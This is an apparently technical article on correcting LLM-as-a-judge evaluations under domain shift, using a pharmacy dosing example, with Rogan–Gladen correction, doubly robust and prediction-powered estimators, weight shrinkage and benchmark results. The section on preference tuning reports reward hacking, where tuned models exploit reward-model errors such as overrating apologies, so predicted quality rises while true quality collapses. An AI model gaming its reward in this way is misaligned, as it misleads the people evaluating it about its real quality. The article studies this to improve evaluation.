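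Epidemiologists have long had to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judges. It uses the judge's sensitivity $q_1$, the share of acceptable answers that it passes, and its specificity $q_0$, the share of unacceptable answers that it fails. The overall pass rate $p$ includes correct and mistaken passes, and solving for $V$ gives the estimator:

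$$p=q_1V+(1-q_0)(1-V)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad V=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

On the chat ratings, the judge's sensitivity is 0.99 and its specificity is 0.689. The corrected pharmacy estimate is (0.819 + 0.689 − 1) / (0.99 + 0.689 − 1) = 0.748.

Every correction so far relies on some property of the judge being the same in both domains. The table compares the corrections in the example and in a variant where the judge passes 29% of unacceptable answers of every kind, including dosing. The true value is 0.73 in both cases.

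| Method | What must hold | More lenient on dosing | Same error rates for all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | Mistaken passes and mistaken fails cancel in the target | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Subtract the average error | The average error is the same | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Convert each verdict | People accept the same share of passed answers, and of failed ones | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Rogan–Gladen | The judge passes the same share of acceptable answers, and of unacceptable ones | 0.75 | 0.73 |

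Lee and colleagues argue that the last assumption suits judges best, because a team normally uses the same judge and instructions in both places while the quality of the answers varies. The general form of this assumption is label shift, which Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, define as a change in how common each outcome is while the features of each outcome stay the same. Lee, Ma and Zhao consider label shift natural where the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. The pharmacy fits the assumption less well, because dosing accounts for 56% of the unacceptable answers there but 17% on chat, so the typical unacceptable answer is different.

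If the true rates in the target are $q_1'$ and $q_0'$, substituting them into the pass rate gives the error of the corrected estimate:

$$\hat V-V=\frac{V\,(q_1'-q_1)-(1-V)(q_0'-q_0)}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

At the pharmacy, specificity falls from 0.689 to 0.643, and the error is 0.27 × 0.046 / 0.679 = 0.018. The denominator, Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. With a $J$ of 0.2, the same fall in specificity would produce an error of 0.06.

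In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can make the comparison between them less accurate. Two judges marked answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to exam questions with known correct answers. In biology, Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 points. The judges had $J$ values of 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's answers, and 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's. Their raw verdicts put Gemma behind by 12.7 and 11.5 points, and correcting both models with one shared pair of error rates widened the gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points. In mathematics, the judges were better and their $J$ values did not clearly differ between the models, but the shared correction still gave a difference of 6 to 9 points when the true difference was 0.3.

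The assumption that a judge's error rates are the same in the source and target domains matters most when the misbehaviour is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar, and estimated its sensitivity at 0.871 and its specificity at 0.968 from 164 labelled pairs. Suppose a judge with these rates looks for a misbehaviour that occurs in 1% of answers. It flags about 4% of them, and most flags are false. If its specificity is one point lower in the target domain, it flags 5%, and correcting with the source rates gives an estimate of 2.2%, more than twice the true rate. The specificity estimate comes from only 94 dissimilar pairs and has a standard error of 1.8 points, so that sample is too small to detect a one-point difference even in the source domain.

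### Why preference tuning strains transport

Preference tuning makes some good answers more likely, along with some that the scorer overrates by mistake. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Tuning against such a reward model makes apologies more common, and a judge with the same weakness will then overrate the tuned model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that predicting well on the answers used to train the reward model does not guarantee predicting well on the answers that tuning produces.

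*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to one request. Before tuning, the model gives these answers with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, and their chances of being acceptable are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 0.6 times that chance plus 0.4 times a score for an irrelevant feature. If only the third answer has the feature, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the answer least likely to be acceptable gets the highest reward.

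A monotone curve fitted to ratings from before tuning predicts 0.60 for the second answer. It predicts 0.88 for both the first and third, because the third is too rare to affect the fit much. The table uses the earlier formula for the optimally tuned model, in which a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty.

| Model | Share of third answer | Average reward | Predicted acceptable | Truly acceptable |
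|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| $\beta=0.1$ | 9% | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| $\beta=0.05$ | 23% | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| $\beta=0.02$ | 86% | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Moderate tuning improves the model, and the calibrated prediction is nearly right. With a weak penalty, the prediction keeps rising while quality collapses, and the mean residual reaches −0.41. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) found the same sequence when it varied where a reward model makes its errors. If the reward model ranked the best answers in reverse order, the tuned model's win rate looked acceptable while the model stayed close to the original, then collapsed as the model moved further away.

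Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this growing gap between reward and quality in 2022. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), later work has found the same pattern in DPO and in systems that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. But *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some errors in a reward model barely affect training and others help, depending on the starting model and the training method. Errors can help because, without them, the model can shift probability toward answers with a mediocre reward and stop improving.

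The whole table covers the case where a team evaluates with the same scorer it tuned against. A different judge avoids the problem to the extent that its errors differ from that scorer's, so a team should at least avoid evaluating with the reward model it used in training.

### How accurate scorers are in new domains

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested how changes of wording and of domain affect the accuracy of reward models. Generative reward models score an answer by the probability they assign to "yes" when asked whether the answer is good. After training on mathematics, they correctly ranked 97.9% of pairs on held-out mathematics, 91.8% on another set of mathematics problems, and 56.3% on chat and code, where guessing would get 50%. The chat preferences came from a language model, not from people.

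The log-ratio that DPO uses as its reward can also score answers, but Razin and colleagues found that this kind of reward model depends heavily on exact wording. They trained one to score answers that agree with a statement higher than answers that disagree. It ranked every pair correctly in the original wording, but only about 2% of pairs after paraphrasing. An ordinary reward model trained on the same data made no errors on the paraphrases. When the domain changed, however, DPO reward models did about as well as ordinary ones or better.

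Medicine has the most evidence on general judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies in which judges agreed with experts on 66% to 96% of items, with a median of 83%. Agreement depends on what counts as the expert view. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. Small changes to the material can also affect agreement more than the choice of field does. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts and 0.24 when it checked altered ones.

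*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement between LLM judges and human raters of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured work, such as extracting facts from records, and 0.47 to 0.71 for diagnosis and safety. Physicians agreed with one another at only 0.57 to 0.73 on the harder tasks, so part of the judges' apparent error is disagreement about the right rating. Dosing advice is probably closer to diagnosis and safety, so a judge that agrees with chat raters 90% of the time may do much worse on it.

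A judge can also agree closely with human raters and still have a large bias. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge of answers to legal questions agreed with human raters on 88.3% of the answers, but it passed 62.1% of them while the humans passed 72.0%. Nearly all its errors were answers it wrongly failed. This judge was too strict, while the one in the running example is too lenient, so a team can't assume that the bias will have the same sign in a new domain.

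Afrin and Shihab also measured how well calibration carries over between tasks. Across 448 transfers with eight small judges, Platt scaling, which has two parameters, made the judge's probabilities worse in 34% of cases. Temperature scaling, which has one parameter and only makes the scores more or less extreme, made them worse in 13%, or 9% with 16 labels from the target task. They fitted each curve to only 24 examples from the source task, so sampling noise explains some of the harm and gives the simpler method an advantage.

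Better judges gained less from calibration fitted on other tasks. Platt scaling made results worse in 55% of transfers for four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and it raised the average squared error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.232 to about 0.284. Afrin and Shihab also tried a correction for label shift on the eight small judges. It made results worse in 49% of transfers, which is evidence against assuming that error rates stay the same across tasks as different as mathematics and summarising.

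### Accuracy estimators built for classifiers

Several methods estimate a classifier's accuracy in a new domain without labels there. Average confidence takes the mean probability that the classifier gives to its chosen labels. This is the direct method with the classifier as its own judge, and it is right only if average confidence equals accuracy in the target domain. Garg and colleagues' thresholded version uses the share of target examples with confidence above a cutoff set on source data. Agreement methods train a classifier twice with different random seeds and use the share of target examples on which the two copies agree, which counts shared mistakes as correct.

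In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by using an outside model. Their method, FRAP, takes predictions from a broadly trained model such as CLIP, which matches images to text, and rescales its confidence to resemble the classifier's. It then averages the two models' predictions, giving more weight to the more confident one, and measures how closely the classifier's predictions match that average. The estimated error is the share of target examples whose match falls below a cutoff chosen on labelled data. Across image benchmarks, FRAP's estimates were off by 6.53 points on average, compared with 6.72 for the best earlier method. With SigLIP as the outside model, the error was 7.32 points, so the improvement depends on which model the user picks.

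All these methods need a fixed list of labels, which open-ended answers don't have. The probability of an open-ended answer also depends on both how predictable the wording is and whether the content is right. The usual substitutes are to ask the model how confident it is or to generate several answers and see how often they agree.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether agreement among a model's answers to the same question predicts accuracy, using 265,000 answers to science and mathematics questions. Agreement was higher on questions that the models got right, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. Agreement also greatly overestimated average accuracy, exceeding it by 21 to 41 points on the science questions, depending on the model and instructions. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, had the largest gap, with 89% agreement and 48% accuracy. Even when at least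 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. In a smaller check, GPT and Claude models also shared wrong answers more often than expected by chance, so using a model from another company doesn't guarantee independent errors.

Preference tuning may be part of the reason. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports that pretrained models have fairly accurate confidence and that tuning on human feedback makes them overconfident. Its method uses the pretrained model's confidence on unlabelled target questions to correct the tuned model's confidence. When the two models give different answers, the pretrained model's confidence is too low for the tuned model's answer, so the method has to account for disagreement.

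Confidence measured as a model generates an answer may transfer better than a trained predictor of which requests are hard. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) found that average token log-probability did at least as well as trained estimators on familiar questions and much better when the questions changed. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used agreement between samples to calibrate confidence and applied the result to mathematics problems in other languages. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities.

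These experiments mostly use short answers that are right or wrong. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) examines individual claims in longer text. Stated confidence carried some information about whether a claim was correct, but agreement between samples was a poor substitute because separate samples often repeated the same error. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that results for free-form answers also depend on how researchers define a correct answer. A pharmacist may reject an answer whose claims are all true because it leaves out the maximum dose, and confidence in those claims would not reveal the omission.

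A more workable use is to estimate the accuracy of the judge, which does have a fixed list of labels. If the judge passes a share $p$ of the target answers and its accuracy there is $a$, its mistaken passes and mistaken fails add up to $1-a$, so

$$p-(1-a)\;\le\;V\;\le\;p+(1-a)$$

In the running example, the judge's accuracy $a$ at the pharmacy is 0.896, which puts $V$ between 0.715 and 0.923. This range contains the true value of 0.73, but it is wide even though $a$ is known exactly. If the estimate of $a$ were six points too high, a typical error for FRAP on images, the range would be 0.775 to 0.863 and would exclude the true value.

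## Combining predicted ratings with weighted corrections

Predicted ratings are precise but can be badly biased, while reweighted ratings can remove the bias but are noisy. The doubly robust estimator starts from the predictions and uses the reweighted ratings only to correct them. It averages the judge's scores over $N$ target answers, then adds the weighted average residual (human rating minus predicted rating) over $n$ rated source answers:

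$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j)\;+\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat w(x_i,y_i)\,\big[r_i-f(x_i,y_i)\big]$$

The tildes mark target examples, and $\hat w$ is the estimated weight of a request and its answer. The direct method's error is the mean residual in the target, which the team cannot observe. But this error equals a source average by the importance-weighting identity, $\mathbb{E}_T[r-f]=\mathbb{E}_S[w\,(r-f)]$, and the second term estimates that average.

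In the running example, the judge alone gives 0.819. The table works out the correction with and without weights.

| Kind of request | Mean residual | Share of source | Share of target | Unweighted correction | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | −0.02 | 70% | 20% | −0.0140 | −0.004 |
| Technical | −0.05 | 25% | 50% | −0.0125 | −0.025 |
| Dosing | −0.20 | 5% | 30% | −0.0100 | −0.060 |
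| Total | | | | −0.0365 | −0.089 |
| Estimate | | | | **0.7825** | **0.73** |

The weighted correction recovers the true value of 0.73. It is also less noisy than a weighted average of the ratings themselves, because the judge disagrees with people on only about 5% of chat answers, so most residuals are zero.

In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) brought the doubly robust estimator to policy evaluation from survey statistics, where a form of it dates from 1976. They tested it on nine classification datasets, revealing the outcome of only one randomly chosen label per example. The direct method had a large bias because its linear model fitted poorly. Weighting and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, but the doubly robust estimator varied less. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use the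 same construction as a training objective that needs only one of the preference model and the reference policy to be correct.

### What "either one right" promises

Suppose the team has fixed $f$ and $\hat w$ before looking at the data it averages, and write $w$ for the true weights. Then

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\text{DR}}]-V&=\mathbb{E}_S[\hat w\,(r-f)]-\mathbb{E}_T[r-f]\\&=\mathbb{E}_S\big[(\hat w-w)\,(r-f)\big]\end{aligned}$$

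The bias of the combined estimate is the average product of the weight error and the prediction error. It is zero if either the weights are right or the predictions are right on average for each request and answer. Dudík and colleagues derive the equivalent formula for a change of policy. Setting every weight to zero gives the direct method, and setting every prediction to zero gives plain weighting.

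When the predicted ratings and the weights are both slightly wrong, the error in the doubly robust estimate depends on the product of their errors. If the team estimates the dosing weight as 5 instead of 6, the estimate is too high by 0.05 × 1 × 0.20 = 0.01. An estimate that only weights the ratings, without normalising, would be off by 0.025. Halving the judge's error on dosing would reduce the doubly robust bias to 0.005.

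Errors in the judge's ratings and errors in the weights bias the estimate only where both occur on the same kind of request. If the judge misrates only everyday answers and the weights are wrong only for dosing questions, the estimate stays unbiased. Both are likely to be wrong on rare kinds of request, though, because both models have few examples of them to learn from.

Even a correct judge or correct weights would not protect the estimate against rating shift, because every residual comes from a chat rater. The weighted corrections also can't fix the judge's errors where the source has no data. The source has no prescription records, for example, so that part of the estimate is simply the direct method.

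### Prediction-powered inference under shift

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023 for a small labelled sample and a large unlabelled one from the same distribution. It is the doubly robust estimator with every weight equal to 1, which is correct when nothing has shifted. Under shift, the bias formula becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_S[(1-w)(r-f)]=\mathbb{E}_S[r-f]-\mathbb{E}_T[r-f]$$

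Xiang and colleagues prove this result for a change of model. At the pharmacy, the bias is −0.0365 + 0.089 = 0.0525, and neither more chat ratings nor more judged pharmacy answers would reduce it. If the team has already calibrated the judge by isotonic regression on the same chat ratings, the unweighted residual is exactly zero, so the method does not change the estimate.

Later versions multiply the contribution of the predictions by a constant $\lambda$. In a form that Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, generalise to other statistics,

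$$\hat V_\lambda=\bar r_S+\lambda\,(\bar f_T-\bar f_S)$$

where the bars are sample averages. Without shift, the bracket is zero on average, so the team can choose $\lambda$ to minimise the variance. The result is then at least as precise, in large samples, as the labelled data alone. With shift, $\lambda$ also affects the bias. For 1,000 chat ratings and 10,000 judged pharmacy answers, the variance-minimising value is about 0.79. It gives an estimate of 0.80, which is worse than 0.7825 because it stays closer to the chat average of 0.855.

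Zou and colleagues correct this by weighting each rating and prediction in the labelled sample by the odds that an example like it is unlabelled. In the example, the weighted chat averages become 0.73 for the ratings and 0.819 for the judge's predictions. The bracket is again zero on average, so every $\lambda$ gives 0.73. Their guarantee holds however poor the judge is, provided the labelling probabilities are correct, whether known from the study design or estimated with a suitable model. If the weights are wrong but the predictions are right, the bias generally disappears only when $\lambda$ is 1.

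They also distinguish the average over unlabelled examples from the average over all examples. Pooling 1,000 chat requests with 10,000 from the pharmacy gives a true average of 0.741, but the pharmacy needs the average for its own requests.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research*, use a language model's output as a feature for predicting human responses. In their pricing study, simulated customers bought 30% of the time, compared with 44% for real customers. Such output is too biased to replace human responses, but it can still help a fitted model predict them. The paper provides a weighted estimator for known weights and a doubly robust estimator for estimated weights.

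*Multi-Source Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reweights predictions from several sources and corrects them with residuals from labelled target examples, so the pharmacy could use it only after collecting some ratings of its own.

### Cross-fitting

A model that has learned from a rating will usually predict that rating better than a new one. Its residuals on the training data are therefore too small, and so is the correction. In the extreme case, a calibration curve reproduces every chat rating, so the residuals are all zero and the estimate is the same as the direct method's.

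Cross-fitting avoids this while still using every rating. Guerdan and colleagues split the source data into several folds. For each fold, they fit the rating predictor and the weights on the other folds, then compute residuals on the held-out fold. They average the estimates from all the folds. With five folds and 1,000 ratings, each model trains on 800 ratings, and each rating contributes one residual.

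A frozen judge built without the ratings needs no cross-fitting, but a calibration curve fitted to its scores does. Ratings from the same conversation should stay in the same fold, because near-copies in the training data would make the residuals too small again.

### The confidence interval

The standard error combines the noise in the judge's target average with the noise in the correction:

$$\text{SE}^2\approx\frac{\operatorname{Var}_T(f)}{N}+\frac{\mathbb{E}_S\big[\hat w^2(r-f)^2\big]}{n}$$

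With pass or fail verdicts on 10,000 pharmacy answers and 1,000 chat ratings, the verdicts contribute 0.000015 to the variance and the correction contributes 0.000446. The standard error is 0.021, nearly all of it from the correction. Dosing answers account for 85% of the correction's variance, so rating more of them would reduce the standard error far more than judging more pharmacy answers.

| Estimator | Average estimate | Standard error | Typical 95% interval |
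|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.819 | 0.004 | 0.81 to 0.83 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.7825 | 0.008 | 0.77 to 0.80 |
| Weighted ratings, normalised | 0.73 | 0.027 | 0.68 to 0.78 |
| Doubly robust | 0.73 | 0.021 | 0.69 to 0.77 |

The two narrowest intervals exclude the true value because a standard error measures noise, not bias. With a launch threshold of 0.75, a team using prediction-powered inference would approve the assistant with apparent confidence.

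The doubly robust interval is valid only if the remaining bias is small compared with the standard error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the bias is at most the root-mean-square error of the weights times that of the predictions, so this product must shrink faster than $1/\sqrt N$ (the product-rate condition). Guerdan and colleagues note that it is enough for each error to shrink faster than $N^{-1/4}$. For $N=10{,}000$, $N^{-1/4}$ is 0.1, so two fairly rough models with errors of 0.1 each give a bias of at most 0.01, or $1/\sqrt N$, which is no larger than ordinary sampling noise.

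Getting either the weights or the predictions right therefore guarantees less for the interval than for the estimate. If the weights stay wrong however much data the team collects, the interval is reliable only if the prediction error shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt N$. With flexible models of ratings, it usually shrinks more slowly. The estimate would still approach the true value, but the interval would narrow faster than the bias shrinks and eventually exclude that value.

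The interval also assumes that the average correction is roughly normal. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) mentions Hoeffding's inequality, which avoids this assumption by using only the range of possible values, but its guarantee is very loose. With weights of up to 6, it gives a margin of about ±0.52 for the correction, compared with ±0.04 from the normal approximation. The paper uses the normal approximation in its experiments.

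### When both models are wrong

Combining two plausible models can produce a worse estimate than using one of them alone. Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, simulated a population with an average outcome of 210. Half the outcomes were missing, and the observed half averaged 200. They gave the analyst distorted versions of the four variables that determined both the outcome and whether it was missing.

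The resulting models looked sound. In one sample, the outcome model explained 81% of the variance, and the fitted values of both models correlated at about 0.9 with those from the correct models. Yet none of the doubly robust methods Kang and Schafer tried improved on simply predicting the missing outcomes. They conclude that in some settings "two wrong models are not better than one", but do not claim that this holds for all missing data.

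Robins, Sued and colleagues (2008) reply in *Comment* that the weights in this simulation vary enormously, which makes the doubly robust estimates skewed and erratic. They agree that a prediction-only estimate may be preferable in such cases. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how typical the simulation is, and a team can check whether its own weights vary as much.

The pharmacy estimate could fail in this way. Suppose the classifier gives dosing requests a 0.89 probability of coming from the target, when it should be 0.75. Their weight then rises from 6 to 16, and the doubly robust estimate falls to 0.63, which is slightly further from 0.73 than the judge's uncorrected 0.819. Normalising the weights would raise the estimate to 0.69.

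Even correct weights can make the estimate unreliable when overlap is very weak. Suppose dosing made up one chat request in 10,000 instead of one in 20, so that its weight was 3,000. About 90% of samples of 1,000 ratings would contain no dosing answer, and in most of the others the judge would agree with the rater. So about 98% of samples would correct only the everyday and technical errors and give an estimate near 0.79. The other 2% would include a dosing answer that the judge passed and the rater rejected. That single residual would subtract 3 and give an estimate of about −2.2. The estimator is still unbiased, because its average over all samples is 0.73, but it is useless when there is only one sample to work from.

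Xiang and colleagues give a lower bound on the error in the usual case for a judge whose errors all have the same sign. If the weights in the sample average at most $a$, the direct method is off by at least $b$, and no residual exceeds $C$, then the doubly robust estimate is off by at least $b-Ca$. With an average weight of 0.02, a direct error of 0.089 and residuals of up to 1, the doubly robust estimate is still off by at least 0.069.

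### Switching and shrinking

Even perfect predictions do not remove the noise in the correction. If raters are evenly split on a dosing answer, the best prediction is 0.5, each residual is +0.5 or −0.5, and a weight of 6 turns it into +3 or −3. The usual remedies reduce the large weights, which adds some bias.

*Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (Wang, Agarwal and Dudík, 2016) proposes SWITCH, which uses the prediction alone wherever the weight exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Below the threshold, it uses either plain weighting or, in the SWITCH-DR version, the doubly robust estimator. SWITCH-DR amounts to setting weights above $\tau$ to zero in the correction.

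Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage*, derive two gentler rules by minimising bounds on the mean squared error. If they assume nothing about the quality of the predictions, the result is ordinary clipping, $\min(w,\lambda)$. A bound that takes the predictor's accuracy into account gives

$$\hat w_\lambda=\frac{\lambda\,w}{w^2+\lambda}$$

$\lambda$ sets the strength of the shrinkage. The shrunken weight rises with $w$ up to $w=\sqrt\lambda$ and then falls towards zero. With $\lambda=36$, a weight of 6 becomes 3, and a weight of 600 becomes 0.06. Cases with very large original weights therefore depend almost entirely on the prediction, as in SWITCH, but without a sudden jump.

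The table applies these rules to the pharmacy, with correct weights and 10,000 judged answers. It gives the root-mean-square error, which includes both bias and noise.

| Correction | Dosing weight used | Average estimate | Error with 1,000 ratings | Error with 100 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.819 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| SWITCH-DR, $\tau=3$ | 0 | 0.790 | 0.061 | 0.065 |
| Clipped at 3 | 3 | 0.760 | 0.033 | 0.050 |
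| Smooth shrinkage, $\lambda=36$ | 3 | 0.763 | 0.035 | 0.050 |
| Full weights | 6 | 0.730 | 0.021 | 0.066 |

With 1,000 ratings, the full weights are best. With 100, halving the dosing weight is better than either keeping it or dropping it. The bias from shrinking is the average of the removed weight times the judge's residual, so this bias is smaller when the judge is accurate.

The team doesn't know the true value, so it can't choose a rule from such a table. Wang and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises the estimated variance plus an upper bound on the squared bias. The bound assumes that the predictions could be as wrong as the rating scale allows. Dosing makes up 30% of the target, so the bias could be as large as 0.30 and its square 0.09. With 100 ratings, the full correction has a variance of only 0.004, so the rule would keep the full weights, even though the table shows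 that shrinking is better.

When dosing questions make up one in 10,000 chat requests, the variance is about 0.19, and the rule should switch. But the team has to estimate that variance from its sample, and nine in ten samples contain none of the dosing answers needed to detect it.

On ten classification datasets, SWITCH-DR with this rule did better overall than weighting, the direct method and the ordinary doubly robust estimator. Its advantage grew when Wang and colleagues added noise to the outcomes. Su and colleagues tested their rules under 108 conditions built from nine datasets, and their estimators usually beat earlier ones. They also found that one method of training the predictor, designed for the ordinary doubly robust estimator, worked badly with shrunken weights, so a team should choose the training method and the shrinkage together. These tests involved few possible actions,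 and weights for long text can be far more extreme.

*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes another form of shrinkage, which raises each weight to a power below 1. For example, taking the square root turns a weight of 6 into 2.4 and a weight of 0.286 into 0.53. The best power depends on the severity of the shift, the noise and the errors in both models, and these are mostly unknown.

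Wang and colleagues prove that when requests rarely repeat and no reliable model of ratings exists, no estimator can improve on plain weighting by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Larger gains depend on accurate predicted ratings. *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) covers the setting where the same few actions recur and the request doesn't vary. It shows that a switch estimator is optimal there up to a constant factor and becomes plain weighting once the sample is large.

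### Conversations and other sequences

Jiang and Li extend the estimator to sequences by applying it at every step, starting from the last. For a conversation with a rating $r_t$ for each reply, the estimate from reply $t$ onwards is

$$\hat V_t=\hat v(h_t)+\rho_t\,\big[\,r_t+\hat V_{t+1}-\hat q(h_t,y_t)\,\big]$$

Here $h_t$ is the conversation before the reply, $y_t$ is the old model's reply, and $\rho_t$ is how many times as likely the new model is to give that reply as the old model. $\hat q$ is the predicted total of this rating and all later ones if the new model takes over after $y_t$, and $\hat v$ is the average of $\hat q$ over the new model's possible replies. After the last reply, $\hat V$ is zero.

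Suppose a conversation has two replies, both rated 1. The calculation starts with the second reply, where $\hat v=0.7$, $\hat q=0.8$ and $\rho=2$ give 0.7 + 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 1.1. This result is added to the first reply's rating, so $\hat v=1.5$, $\hat q=1.4$ and $\rho=0.5$ give a total of 1.5 + 0.5 × (1 + 1.1 − 1.4) = 1.85. The team averages these totals over all conversations. If every prediction is zero, the formula reduces to weighting each rating by the product of the ratios up to that reply.

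The estimate is unbiased if the ratios are correct and the predictions come from separate data. Good predictions remove much of the noise due to the old model's choice of replies, but not the noise due to raters or to customers' unpredictable messages. In later steps, that remaining noise is multiplied by every earlier ratio. Under the earlier assumptions about 50-token replies, the total includes the variance of the tenth rating multiplied by about 148.

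Jiang and Li prove that in certain settings no unbiased estimator can have a lower variance. They also propose a variant that reduces the noise from customers' messages by also subtracting the predicted value of the conversation after each message. This variant needs an accurate model of how customers respond, and its bias grows with the difference between modelled and real customers.

For processes with no fixed end, *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) replaces the product of ratios with a single ratio of how often each state occurs in the long run. The estimate is accurate if either that ratio or the predicted value is accurate. Whole conversations almost never repeat, so a team could use this method only if a short summary, such as the topic and the medicines mentioned so far, captured everything that affects later replies and ratings.

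## How the estimators have done on language models

Four studies have tested these estimators on language models' answers, using ratings withheld from the estimators. Two of them, by Landesberg and Narayan and by Xiang and colleagues, change the model but keep the same mix of prompts, so they test answer shift rather than a move to a new domain. Guerdan and colleagues change both the conversations and their raters. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* follows two months of traffic on one website, where the mix of requests and models changed on its own.

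### The same prompts, a different model

Landesberg and Narayan took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models, and had five policies answer each one. The old model was Llama 3.3 70B. The other four were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with different instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy that gave deliberately confusing, unhelpful answers. GPT-5 rated all the answers in place of people, and GPT-4.1 nano, which is about 16 times cheaper, served as the judge. Both are OpenAI models, so the judge's scores may match GPT-5's ratings more closely than they would match human ratings.

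The estimators learned how judge scores relate to ratings from a labelled share of the old model's answers, between 5% and 100%, and then estimated the average rating of every policy. The benchmark has 16,250 runs, covering 13 estimators, 25 combinations of sample size and labelled share, and 50 random seeds. The table gives averages over all settings for seven of the estimators. Ratings run from 0 to 1, and every method except the raw judge uses calibrated scores.

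| Estimator | Pairs of policies ranked correctly | Typical error | Coverage of 95% intervals | Typical standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 90.9% | 0.083 | 0% | 0.004 |
| Calibrated direct method | 91.8% | 0.022 | 85% | 0.007 |
| Calibrated direct method, using answer length | 94.4% | 0.026 | 86% | 0.007 |
| Self-normalised weighting | 38.3% | 0.160 | 98% | 0.182 |
| Weighting with smoothed weights | 47.1% | 0.025 | 99% | 0.096 |
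| Doubly robust, raw weights | 78.3% | 0.046 | 99% | 0.037 |
| Doubly robust, smoothed weights and answer length | 94.1% | 0.026 | 99% | 0.024 |

The ranking scores are less impressive than they look, because four of the ten pairs among the five policies include the unhelpful one, which is easy to rank last. If a method always ranks it last, an overall score of 94.4% means about 91% on the other six pairs, and the raw judge's 90.9% means about 85%. One of those six pairs compares two runs of the same model.

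Calibration improved the ranking a little and the estimated values a lot. The raw judge's error was about 21 times its standard error, so none of its intervals contained the true value.

Self-normalised weighting ranked the policies worse than guessing would. Its intervals nearly always contained the true value, but only because they extended about 0.36 on either side of the estimate. These problems came partly from unreliable token probabilities, which gave an effective sample size of only 26% even for the second run of the old model.

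Smoothing the weights cut the error to 0.025 but left the ranking close to chance. Nearly even weights produce an estimate close to the old model's average for every policy, which would explain the poor ranking. It would also explain the low error, because the error figures leave out the unhelpful policy and the remaining policies have similar true averages.

With 1,000 prompts and 50 labels, uncertainty about the calibration curve made up about 90% of the variance. Treating the curve as known gave 95% intervals that contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time across settings. A jackknife, which refits the curve with one part of the labels left out at a time, raised coverage to 70% to 89%. Landesberg and Narayan got 93% to 99% by resampling the data 2,000 times, refitting the curve each time, and adding the average residual on held-out labels.

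In the best setting, 250 GPT-5 ratings of the old model's answers, together with the judge's scores for all 25,000 answers, were enough to rank 99% of pairs correctly. The average over all settings was 94%. The best setting cost about $4, compared with $55 for rating every answer with GPT-5. The saving could be larger if people supplied the labels, because labels would then make up most of the cost.

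### The transport check and its price

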